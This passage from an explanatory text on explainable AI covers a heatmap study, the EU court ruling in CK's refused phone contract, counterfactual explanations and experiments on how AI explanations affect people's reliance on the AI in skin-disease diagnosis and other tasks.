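| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The accessible scheme, Cividis, had wider gaps than Coolwarm, the ordinary blue, white and red one. The size of this disadvantage is uncertain because the paper lists all 455 people for every scheme, but its significance tests for these two are consistent with samples about a quarter of that size.

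Labarta and colleagues conclude that the results validate CUE, because difficulty in seeing a heatmap carried over into the later stages. The ratings fit that account, but the study measured comprehension by confidence, and people can be confident about a heatmap they have misunderstood. It measured interpretation by accuracy, which poor legibility couldn't have lowered much because nearly everyone was guessing. A fairer test would use a task that people can do with a clear heatmap, such as spotting the classifier that relies on snow, and then make the colours harder to see.

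## A refused phone contract: explanations by contrast

People turned down by a machine usually want to know why they were refused when they expected to be accepted, which a heatmap wouldn't show. A customer in Austria, known in the court papers as CK, litigated for years to get an answer.

### What the company told her

A mobile phone operator refused CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. According to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), she complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that the information it had not already given her was a trade secret.

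By then the company had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that this didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The company told CK nothing new after the ruling. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, still considered that the company had done enough and declined to act, so CK sued again.

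The Vienna court that heard this second case appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give CK. The expert said it had to disclose at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check the information, the company would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

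There was good reason to want a check, because the score CK received showed very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, so the explanation was legible, but it was apparently not faithful to the decision.

### What the Court of Justice required

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision that significantly affects them is based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice compared the words used for "meaningful" in different language versions of the law. Some stressed usefulness or relevance, others stressed importance, and the English and German words stressed both intelligibility and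 value. The court decided that the information should have all these qualities.

On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that people can demand a concise and easily intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. So the explanation has to be faithful as well as legible. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the company can't use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse for not explaining it.

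Sending her the algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, does not meet the requirement, because the Court found neither concise and intelligible enough. The right exists mainly so that people can respond to an automated decision and contest it, and they can't contest reasons they don't understand. The apartment experiments support the Court here, since seeing the eight-fact formula made its predictions harder to guess.

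But the expert's long list was meant to let CK check whether the short explanation was true. The Court partly provided for this. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore couldn't keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Under this arrangement, someone able to check the formula can see it, but only after a dispute has begun.

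The Court also suggested that, in a case like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the company's two assessments of her really differed, it had to explain the difference. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the Court doesn't decide the dispute itself, but that its interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

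### The newer right in Article 86

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a second right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, as given by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask the organisation that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, in any category but one. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, notes that the list includes credit scoring of individuals but not the detection of financial fraud.

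Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" a system's output, so it can apply when a bank officer reads a risk score and then decides. The GDPR right, by contrast, covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties that go with them, until 2 December 2027. It didn't postpone Article 86, so on paper the right seems to apply already, but it depends on the high-risk category, whose rules are not yet in force. *Data Governance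 for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that in practice the right follows the later date.

If a high-risk system is in use before the Act's rules for it start to apply, the Act will cover it only once somebody significantly changes its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender that keeps its old scoring model might therefore owe applicants no explanation under Article 86 for years.

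The European consumer organisation BEUC thinks the ruling in CK's case should also guide the interpretation of Article 86. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) asks for official guidelines that would have companies explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. A company that refuses to explain would have a short deadline to give its reasons.

### Why this and not that

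The Court told companies to be concise, which leaves them to choose what to include. Psychologists and philosophers have studied how people make that choice when they explain things to one another. In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed their work in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, because he thought AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

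One of his main conclusions is that people ask for contrasts. They want to know why one thing happened *rather than* another, even if they mention only the first. Philosophers call the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. With different foils, the same refusal needs different answers. Here are three questions CK might have asked, with invented answers:

| Question | Answer |
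|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me rather than accept me? | Your income is below the level we require at your age. |
| Why me and not my neighbour, who earns the same? | She is ten years older than you. |
| Why refuse me when my score was very good? | The operator received a different score from the one we sent you. |

All three answers could be true at once, but each addresses only one of the questions. The Court was asking for the third kind when it demanded that the company explain the difference between its two assessments.

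Miller also found that people select which causes to include in an explanation. They tend to pick out unusual causes and ignore conditions that are always present. A complete account of a house fire would include the oxygen in the air, but an investigator names the faulty wire. People are also less satisfied with statistics than with causes. If a company tells CK that "30% of customers like you miss payments", she has a reason to expect a refusal, but she will probably still want to know why these customers miss payments.

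Finally, Miller describes explaining as a kind of conversation. The explainer considers what the listener already knows, tells her only what she needs to hear, and answers her follow-up questions. A company can't do this with a printed refusal, however well it chooses the contents.

Two interview studies from the University of Vienna suggest that explaining algorithms through conversation has benefits. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) explained an algorithm to 30 people through text, an interactive display or a dialogue. The Austrian employment agency had planned to use the algorithm to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work, based on facts such as age, gender and education, but dropped the plan before using it regularly. People were more engaged in the dialogue, and the researchers could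 see more of what each person had understood. Participants could discuss whether the algorithm was fair, though the detail and quality of their arguments depended on how well they understood it.

In the second study, *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people with little technical knowledge to decide whether an organisation should adopt an AI system. The study used two systems, one that predicted employment and a health wristband for elderly people in care. Participants could question a researcher in two 15-minute sessions. Those who thought the system was risky mostly asked why anyone wanted to introduce it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked.

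People became more confident in their decisions after getting answers. But they had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how well they understood the system, and some tried to rely on someone else to understand it. So conversation, too, can increase confidence while leaving gaps, since people have no reason to ask about facts they don't know are missing.

### The smallest change that alters the decision

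A counterfactual explanation answers one kind of contrastive question by telling a person what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They sought the smallest change to the input that leads to the desired output, and gave an example along the lines of "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan."

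To find such a change, software searches for a new input *x′* that solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here *x* is the person's real data, *f* is the model and *y′* is the output she wants. The first term penalises an *x′* for which the model's output differs from *y′*, and the second penalises an *x′* that is far from *x*. The number *λ* sets the weight of the first term, and the software raises it until the difference from *y′* is small enough to ignore.

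Distance needs a common unit, because a year of age and a euro of income aren't comparable. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each fact by the amount that people typically differ in it:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. Each person's income is some distance from the middle income in the data, and the MAD for income is the middle one of those distances.

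Suppose a phone company scores applicants by doubling their yearly income in thousands of euros and adding their age. It accepts anyone with at least 80 points. Nina is 26 and earns 22,000 euros, so she scores 44 + 26 = 70, and the company refuses her. Among its customers, the MAD is 5,000 euros for income and 10 years for age. The last column of the table below shows the whole quantity to be minimised when *λ* is 1.

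| Change to Nina's data | New score | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Earns 2,000 euros more | 74 | 0.4 | 36.4 |
| Earns 5,000 euros more | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| Is ten years older | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| Earns 10,000 euros more | 90 | 2 | 102 |

Earning 5,000 euros more and being ten years older are equally good solutions. (Strictly, when *λ* is 1 the best pay rise is 4,975 euros, which leaves Nina at 79.95 points, because the formula accepts a tiny miss in return for a slightly smaller change. When *λ* is 100 the best rise is 4,999.75 euros, which is why the software keeps raising it.)

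Nina can look for a better-paid job, but she can't become 36 by next month. The formula treats the two changes alike because it measures how much people differ, not how hard it is for them to change. Even the pay rise may be easy for someone who can work more hours and impossible for someone who looks after a sick parent.

A programmer can stop the software from changing age, so that it suggests only the pay rise. Whether this is better for Nina depends on what she wants. Wachter and colleagues thought a counterfactual could help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. Being told to be ten years older won't help Nina get a better result, but it may be the most useful fact for contesting the decision, because it shows that the company marks young people down. She won't learn this if she hears only about the pay rise. A single counterfactual may therefore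 not meet the Court's requirement that people understand which of their data a company used.

Counterfactuals have a clear advantage over LIME's simplified stand-ins. The claim that 5,000 euros more would have changed the result is about the model itself, and anyone who can resubmit Nina's application can test it. Counterfactuals also don't require the company to publish its formula.

People can still draw the wrong general rule from a true counterfactual. Marta, the claims handler, might learn that adding photographs would have cleared a claim that had only a police report, and wrongly expect photographs to help a claim with no documents.

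A counterfactual also doesn't show that the company had a good reason for its rule. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that methods for generating explanations are inadequate in law. It proposes "justifiable AI", which would retrieve a legal rationale or supporting evidence for a decision. Nina learns from her counterfactual that being ten years older would have been enough. To judge whether the company should consider age at all, she would need evidence about how customers of different ages pay their bills.

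### Do people learn more from counterfactuals?

In 2023, the psychologists Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne published four experiments, with 731 participants, that compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones. A causal explanation of a refused loan might be "because you asked for a high amount, the bank refused", and a counterfactual one "if you had asked for a lower amount, the bank would have approved". Participants saw the facts given to an AI, its decision and an explanation. Some cases were about alcohol and driving, a subject familiar to most people, and others were about the safety of chemicals, which few people know about.

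In the first experiment, people predicted the AI's decisions. They rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful than the causal ones, but their predictions were no more accurate with counterfactual explanations.

In the second experiment, people made their own decisions about the cases instead of predicting the AI's, and counterfactual explanations improved their accuracy more than causal ones did. So the higher ratings in the first experiment may have reflected a real benefit that the prediction task didn't measure. Celar and Byrne's explanation is that a counterfactual leads people to think about two possibilities, what happened and what would have happened otherwise, whereas a causal statement draws attention mainly to the first.

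Familiarity helped only when the AI was right. In those cases, people were more accurate about alcohol than about chemicals and found the explanations more helpful. When the AI was wrong, both results reversed. People who know something about drinking probably expect the AI to agree with them, as viewers of heatmaps seem to, and that expectation is wrong when the AI makes a mistake. They know less about chemicals, so they may attend more closely to what the AI does.

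Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Byrne found a similar split between ratings and performance. Their simulated app judged whether someone who had been drinking was over the legal limit for driving. In their first study, with 127 people, those given counterfactual explanations predicted the app's decisions better than those given none, but no better than those given causal explanations. The counterfactual group was nevertheless more satisfied with the explanations and trusted them more. In a later study with 211 people, ratings and accuracy again diverged.

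The same researchers also compared two kinds of facts. A *categorical* fact, such as a person's sex, has a few possible values, while a *continuous* one, such as body weight, can take any value on a scale. People found explanations about categorical facts easier to understand. When the researchers split each continuous fact into two categories, people predicted the app's decisions more accurately.

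This matters for the method Wachter and colleagues proposed, because its results are often precise numbers. Nina may find it easier to learn from "if you had been in the higher income band" than from "if you had earned 27,000 euros". But the income band leaves out how much more she needs to earn, which she would want to know before applying again, so a company could give her both statements.

Neither set of experiments measured what people do after a machine refuses them something. For people like CK, who have to decide whether to challenge the refusal, an explanation's effect on that choice may matter most.

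### Explanations and appeals

In November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced that explanations make people less inclined to appeal. In their study, described in the ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 British adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Participants gave all their ratings on seven-point scales.

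| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The explanations seem to have worked largely by making people feel respected. The researchers estimate that this accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanation and trust. Courts have good reasons to treat people with respect, but a respectful letter can accompany a wrong ruling as easily as a right one. The press release mentions no test of whether participants could tell right rulings from wrong ones. People who only imagine losing a case may also react differently from people who have lost one.

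Does an explanation that discourages appeals serve the person who gets it? The average intention to appeal can't settle this, because it matters who gives up. Suppose a court rules against 100 people and is wrong about 20 of them. Without an explanation, half of each group appeals. Two different explanations could each reduce the total from 50 appeals to 40:

| | Appeals by the 20 wrongly refused | Appeals by the 80 rightly refused |
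|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 | 40 |
| Reassuring explanation | 8 | 32 |
| Informative explanation | 18 | 22 |

The reassuring explanation makes everyone a little less likely to appeal, and two more people accept a wrong ruling. With the informative one, most people who were wrongly refused learn what went wrong, and many of the others avoid a hopeless appeal. Researchers who measured only the wish to appeal would score the two explanations the same. To distinguish them, they would have to include wrong rulings and count appeals against those rulings separately, as in a test of error detection.

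The Court of Justice's reasoning points towards the informative kind of explanation, since it held that the right to an explanation is mainly meant to let people respond to a decision and contest it. BEUC likewise says that explanations should let people assess whether someone has infringed their rights and decide whether to seek redress. BEUC also cites an earlier ruling in which the Court said that people should be able to decide "whether there is any point" in going to court. On that view, an explanation that gives someone the relevant facts serves her even if she then drops a weak case.

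The company that made the decision usually chooses those facts. If it tells Nina that she needed to earn 5,000 euros more, she will probably look for a better job. If it tells her that she needed to be ten years older, she may call a lawyer. Both statements are true, and the company has an obvious reason to prefer the first. CK could at least see a contradiction, because she had received a very good score along with her refusal. If the company had sent her a poor score and the same statement about equal weighting, she might have had no reason to doubt it.

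## Skin-disease diagnosis: explanations on screen and reliance on the machine

CK received her explanation after the company had refused her, but somebody with an odd-looking mole may read an AI's explanation before deciding whether to see a doctor. If the AI is wrong, a convincing explanation can do harm. Researchers use the term "overreliance" for accepting a machine's incorrect output, as Marta did when she approved five mistaken referrals.

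*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how different explanations affect overreliance on a diagnostic AI among lay people and doctors. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026.

### Four ways to present a diagnosis

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Half of the photographs showed melanomas. Beforehand, everyone took a short lesson on the usual warning signs, such as an asymmetrical shape, an irregular border or several colours.

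An image classifier advised them. The researchers didn't alter its answers, but they chose the photographs so that it was right about ten and wrong about two of the 12 that each person saw. Each person saw its advice in one of four forms:

- **Prediction with confidence.** The screen gave the classifier's diagnosis and how confident it was.
- **Heatmap.** Grad-CAM marked the areas that had counted most.
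- **Similar images.** The screen showed three photographs from the training collection that had the same diagnosis as the classifier's prediction.
- **Written explanation.** GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can also read images, gave a few short reasons for the diagnosis.

The classifier made the diagnosis. The researchers sent GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's answer, and asked it to explain that answer to a lay person. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V therefore wrote reasons for calling it melanoma. It had no access to the classifier's workings, so its text could describe them accurately only by luck. The instructions also told it to list only signs it was certain of and to say nothing else, which gave it little opportunity to express doubt.

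The similar images were also one-sided. If the classifier labelled a mole a melanoma, all three images showed melanomas, even if the mole looked just as much like many harmless ones.

### Higher average accuracy and more errors

With the AI's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows how it changed with each display, in percentage points.

| Display | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
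|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the plain prediction, the written explanation improved people's performance the most when the AI was right and reduced it the most when the AI was wrong. Each of these effects could be chance on its own, but the gap in performance between the two situations was 11.3 points wider with the written explanation, and that difference was statistically reliable. People followed the AI more closely when it explained its prediction in writing, whether or not it was right.

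The average can rise while overreliance gets worse. In a hypothetical example, 100 people use each of these two displays, and each group makes 1,000 decisions where the AI is right and 200 where it is wrong.

| | Plain prediction | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra correct answers when the AI is right | 1,000 × 8.6% = 86 | 1,000 × 13.4% = 134 |
| Correct answers lost when the AI is wrong | 200 × 14.6% = 29 | 200 × 21.1% = 42 |
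| Net gain | 57 | 92 |
| Change in average accuracy | 57 ÷ 1,200 = 4.8 points | 92 ÷ 1,200 = 7.7 points |

A company that looked only at the last row would choose the written explanation. It would get 35 more correct answers overall, but also 13 more mistakes in the cases where people most needed to overrule the AI. If the AI were right less than about 61% of the time, and people reacted to it in the same way, written explanations would lower their average accuracy.

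Nearly all the improvement in average accuracy came from recognising harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. For melanomas it rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. So the AI helped people avoid some false alarms but did not clearly help them find cancers, and missing a cancer is usually worse than a false alarm.

Lay people also ignored a good deal of correct advice. Anyone who copied the classifier every time would have been right 83.3% of the time, compared with the 75.8% that people achieved with its help. Telling them to trust it less would therefore have caused more errors than it prevented. They needed a way to tell which two of the classifier's 12 answers were wrong.

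### Why the written reasons persuaded people

Three dermatologists rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people who read a written explanation still improved about 9 points more than those who saw similar images, and about 11 points more than those who saw a heatmap. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

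Xu and colleagues think the difference comes from how much work each display requires. With a heatmap, people have to work out what the coloured area means, and with similar images, they have to make the comparison themselves. A written explanation names a feature and connects it to the diagnosis for them.

An explanation may also change what people see. In one case the classifier called an irregular but harmless mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". This was true, but it wasn't good evidence of cancer, since some harmless moles are lopsided too. GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but it often relied on ambiguous ones. A reader who checked the description against the photograph would find it accurate and might therefore accept the diagnosis.

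The lesson before the test probably made this worse. The researchers had told GPT-4V to use the same warning signs that participants had just learned, so its reasons would have sounded like a correct application of the lesson. The experiment didn't test this or the other proposed causes separately. Comparing fluent and clumsy explanations with the same content would show how much the wording matters.

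When the AI was wrong, the written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. Confident mistakes are more dangerous than hesitant ones because someone who feels unsure may see a doctor anyway.

### What the physicians did

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each, with a list of 445 diseases to help them complete the names. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Without the AI, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time and included it among their three 16.1%.

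All four displays helped them considerably. The first two columns below show the rise in accuracy in percentage points. The last column compares the rise in correct first diagnoses with that for the plain prediction when the AI was right.

| Display | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis among three | Compared with plain prediction, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with confidence | +25.8 | +45.0 | – |
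| Heatmap | +21.6 | +48.8 | 3.5 lower |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 | 4.8 lower |
| Written explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 | 10.0 lower |

On the stricter measure, physicians did best with the plain prediction, though the differences between displays could be due to chance. They did best with the heatmap on the looser measure. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about two points with any display.

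Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, so a bad explanation "gets caught". If so, the name of the disease is often all they need, because it reminds them of a possibility and they can supply the reasons for and against it themselves. A weak written reason might then put them off a correct diagnosis. That would fit the smaller gain in the last row of the table, but nobody tested it.

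The evidence that physicians caught the AI's errors is weaker than it looks. Their initial accuracy was 11.5%, so if they did about as well on the cases the AI got wrong, complete deference could have lowered their accuracy on those cases by only 11.5 points. Lay people's initial accuracy was about 70%, so it could have fallen much further. To find out whether physicians resisted wrong advice, researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, including when their own first answer was also wrong.

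The physicians were also cautious about correct advice. Even with the AI's help, they put the right diagnosis first in only about 33% of cases, though they included it among their three diagnoses in about 60%. Many seem to have listed the AI's answer as one possibility, which is sensible for a doctor who can order tests. Part of their apparent resistance to the AI's errors may therefore have been a general reluctance to follow it.

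Comparing the physicians with 320 medical students is more helpful, because both groups did the same task and so faced the same difficulty. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for age and other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* attributes this difference to the physicians' clinical experience.

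But this measure can count people as deferential when they only lack skill. Each lay person saw only two photographs that the AI had misjudged. Someone who ignored the AI and had a 50% chance of being right on each would get both wrong a quarter of the time and count as deferential. Someone with an 80% chance would do so only 4% of the time. Deferential lay people had been less accurate than the others before they saw any advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5%). The researchers conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but the definition alone would produce some of this difference in accuracy.

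Written explanations helped the physicians in one way, by giving them a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. However, when the AI was wrong, lay people who read the explanations were worse at judging whether they themselves were right.

Specialists may benefit more from explanations than general practitioners do. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The gain was statistically significant, but while 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

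### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied the order of events. Half the participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The other half saw the advice together with the photograph. The researchers then hid the advice and asked them to reconsider.

Final accuracy was almost the same in the two groups, differing by half a point among lay people and two points among physicians. Both differences could be due to chance. Among people who had already seen the AI's answer, accuracy hardly changed when they reconsidered with it hidden, as one would expect if most of them kept their first answer.

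Showing the answer first seemed to increase deference. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average, and among physicians the largest increase, 19 points, came with written explanations. Neither result was statistically reliable after adjustment for differences between participants. The preprint nevertheless stated that seeing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes when that answer was wrong. The published abstract, listed in Stanford University's *All Publications*, says only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

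A diagnosis could act as an anchor much as an earlier number seemed to in the apartment experiments. A physician who reads "Lyme disease" before she has looked closely at a rash may notice only the signs that fit it.

### Two explanations of overreliance

One explanation is that people avoid effortful thinking when a shortcut is available. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos relied on this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They suspected that people rarely study each of an AI's explanations, but instead form a general impression of the AI's competence and rely on it accordingly. An explanation can then increase trust just by being there, which would help explain why the poor written explanations of moles succeeded.

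If people rely too much on an AI because they don't think about its answers, the interface should prompt them to think. One study tested three ways of doing this with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One version required people to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. Another made them wait for the AI's answer, and a third showed it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was also greater for people who generally enjoy mental effort.

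The other explanation is that people weigh the cost of checking against its benefit. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues developed it in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). A simple version says that a person will check the AI's answer if

$$q \times d \times B > C$$

Here *q* is how likely she thinks the AI is to be wrong, *d* is the chance that checking would reveal the error, *B* is what correcting it is worth to her, and *C* is the time and effort checking takes.

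For example, five of Marta's twenty referrals are mistaken, so *q* is one quarter if she judges it correctly. Suppose she would always recognise a mistake after reading the file, so *d* is 1. If reading a file takes ten minutes, checking is worthwhile only if she values preventing a mistake at more than 40 minutes of her time. If the screen listed the documents beside the AI's reason, reading them might take one minute, and the threshold would fall to four minutes.

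Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their idea in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Some explanations marked the AI's proposed route, which is much easier to follow than a hard maze is to solve. These explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes but made little difference in easy ones, where people could already check the answer easily. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less. Larger rewards for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

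The two accounts lead to different designs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos would have the software interrupt Marta, for instance by asking for her verdict before showing the network's. Vasconcelos and colleagues would make the mistakes easier to find, or give her a better reason to look for them. On the second account, an explanation that is easy to read but hard to check doesn't help. "Main reason: police report" takes a second to read, but it doesn't make the towing receipt any easier to find.

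The written explanations of moles have the same defect. A lay person can quickly confirm that a border is irregular, but she can't tell whether it is irregular *enough* to suggest cancer. In the formula, *d* is small for her however short the text is, and larger for a physician because of the physician's training.

The accounts are compatible, since avoiding effort and weighing whether it is worthwhile can lead to similar behavior. A person who has already worked out her own answer has also done most of the work of checking the AI's. The dermatology results give only weak support to making people answer first, because doing so did not improve final accuracy. Answering first can't supply knowledge that people lack, and it probably works best for those who could have found the error themselves.

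Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and that software for the public show how uncertain the AI is about each case. They also suggest that similar images might be safer for the public than written explanations, because they encourage comparison. Their results give this limited support. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell less with similar images than with written explanations, but more than with the plain prediction. Showing the most similar melanomas next to the most similar harmless moles would be worth testing, since it would give people something to compare.

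### Which kind of written explanation?

For each mole, GPT-4V gave a short list of reasons for a single diagnosis. Language models can also list several possible diagnoses or explain their answer step by step.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared three formats of GPT-4 advice in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2026. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked alone, while the others received advice in one of the three formats.

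| Advice | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice | How often GPT-4 was right |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points higher (could be chance) | 75% |
| Five possible diagnoses with reasons | 2.5 points higher (could be chance) | 65% for its first choice, 80% for any of the five |
| Step-by-step explanation | 12.2 points higher | 80% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column suggests a simpler possibility, that the step-by-step format also gave them better advice. Asking GPT-4 for a different kind of explanation changed its answer. For one patient, whose cancer had begun in her eye and spread, the step-by-step response correctly named melanoma of the eye, while the list of five possibilities did not include melanoma. A radiologist who did better with the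 step-by-step response may simply have copied its answer.

After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the step-by-step group's lead over the other two formats was also no longer statistically significant at the 5% level, but its lead over unaided radiologists remained. An experiment to isolate the effect of the explanation would have to keep the diagnosis the same and change only the text around it.

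Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, came closer to this by keeping the AI equally accurate across kinds of support. They conclude that no kind is best for every task.

In their first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the shape that completed a pattern. The students answered, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, and they could revise their answer at each step. The AI's answer improved their accuracy. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Among cases where a student had initially disagreed with the AI, when the AI was wrong, 33.7% of answers were correct both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, the share of correct answers went from 64.8% to 62.0%, a change that could be due to chance.

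The students' confidence in their first answer mattered more. Those with the lowest confidence switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those with the highest. This fits the idea that people weigh what they stand to gain, although a confident student can be wrong.

The researchers then gave different groups different kinds of support, with an AI that was right about six questions out of ten. Among the 100 students given visual puzzles, no display was reliably better than the AI's answer alone. Students were most accurate when they saw the probability that the AI assigned to each option, and they recovered from its errors least often when they saw written explanations, but these differences could be due to chance.

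The result was different for 80 students who answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Explanations written by a language model led to the highest accuracy and helped students overrule the AI most often when it was wrong, working better even than explanations written by experts. Probabilities were less useful here because the model was often highly confident in wrong answers.

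Cohen and colleagues suggest that the match between explanation and task may be one reason. People can check one verbal argument directly against another, but they have to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes. Vasconcelos and colleagues would say that the first kind of check takes less effort. But the two tasks also used different AI models, and the quality of the explanations may have differed, so the experiments can't show which of these mattered.

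Diagnosing moles is closer to solving the visual puzzles, and explanations of the diagnoses are even harder to check. A student can work out whether a proposed shape completes a puzzle's pattern, but doctors can't confirm a diagnosis from a photograph of a mole in the same way, so they often need a biopsy.

### What happens across many experiments

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have found little overall benefit from adding explanations to an AI's advice. In 2022, Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people made better decisions with an AI's predictions and explanations than without AI, but no better than with the predictions alone. They also found tentative evidence that people and AI work together better on text than on other material, which fits the contrast between logic questions and visual puzzles.

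In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a larger meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations from the AI made no reliable difference to this result.

They also found that combining people with AI tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better at the task and increase it when people were better. The lay people judging moles fit the first pattern, since they did better with the AI than without it but worse than the AI alone. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine.

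An explanation can change people's answers even when its average effect on accuracy is near zero. Suppose a written explanation leads 100 people to give 40 more correct answers when the AI is right and make 40 more mistakes when it is wrong. Overall accuracy stays the same, so a meta-analysis of it would show no effect, even though the 40 extra mistakes might involve melanomas that people would otherwise have shown to a doctor.

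## Written reasoning from language models: readable text and actual causes

GPT-4V explained the mole diagnoses after a separate classifier had made them. Many newer language models write text before their final answer, which researchers call a reasoning trace. If someone asks how far a runner sprints in a week, a model might write "Okay, let's see", restate the question, work through the multiplication and check it before giving the total.

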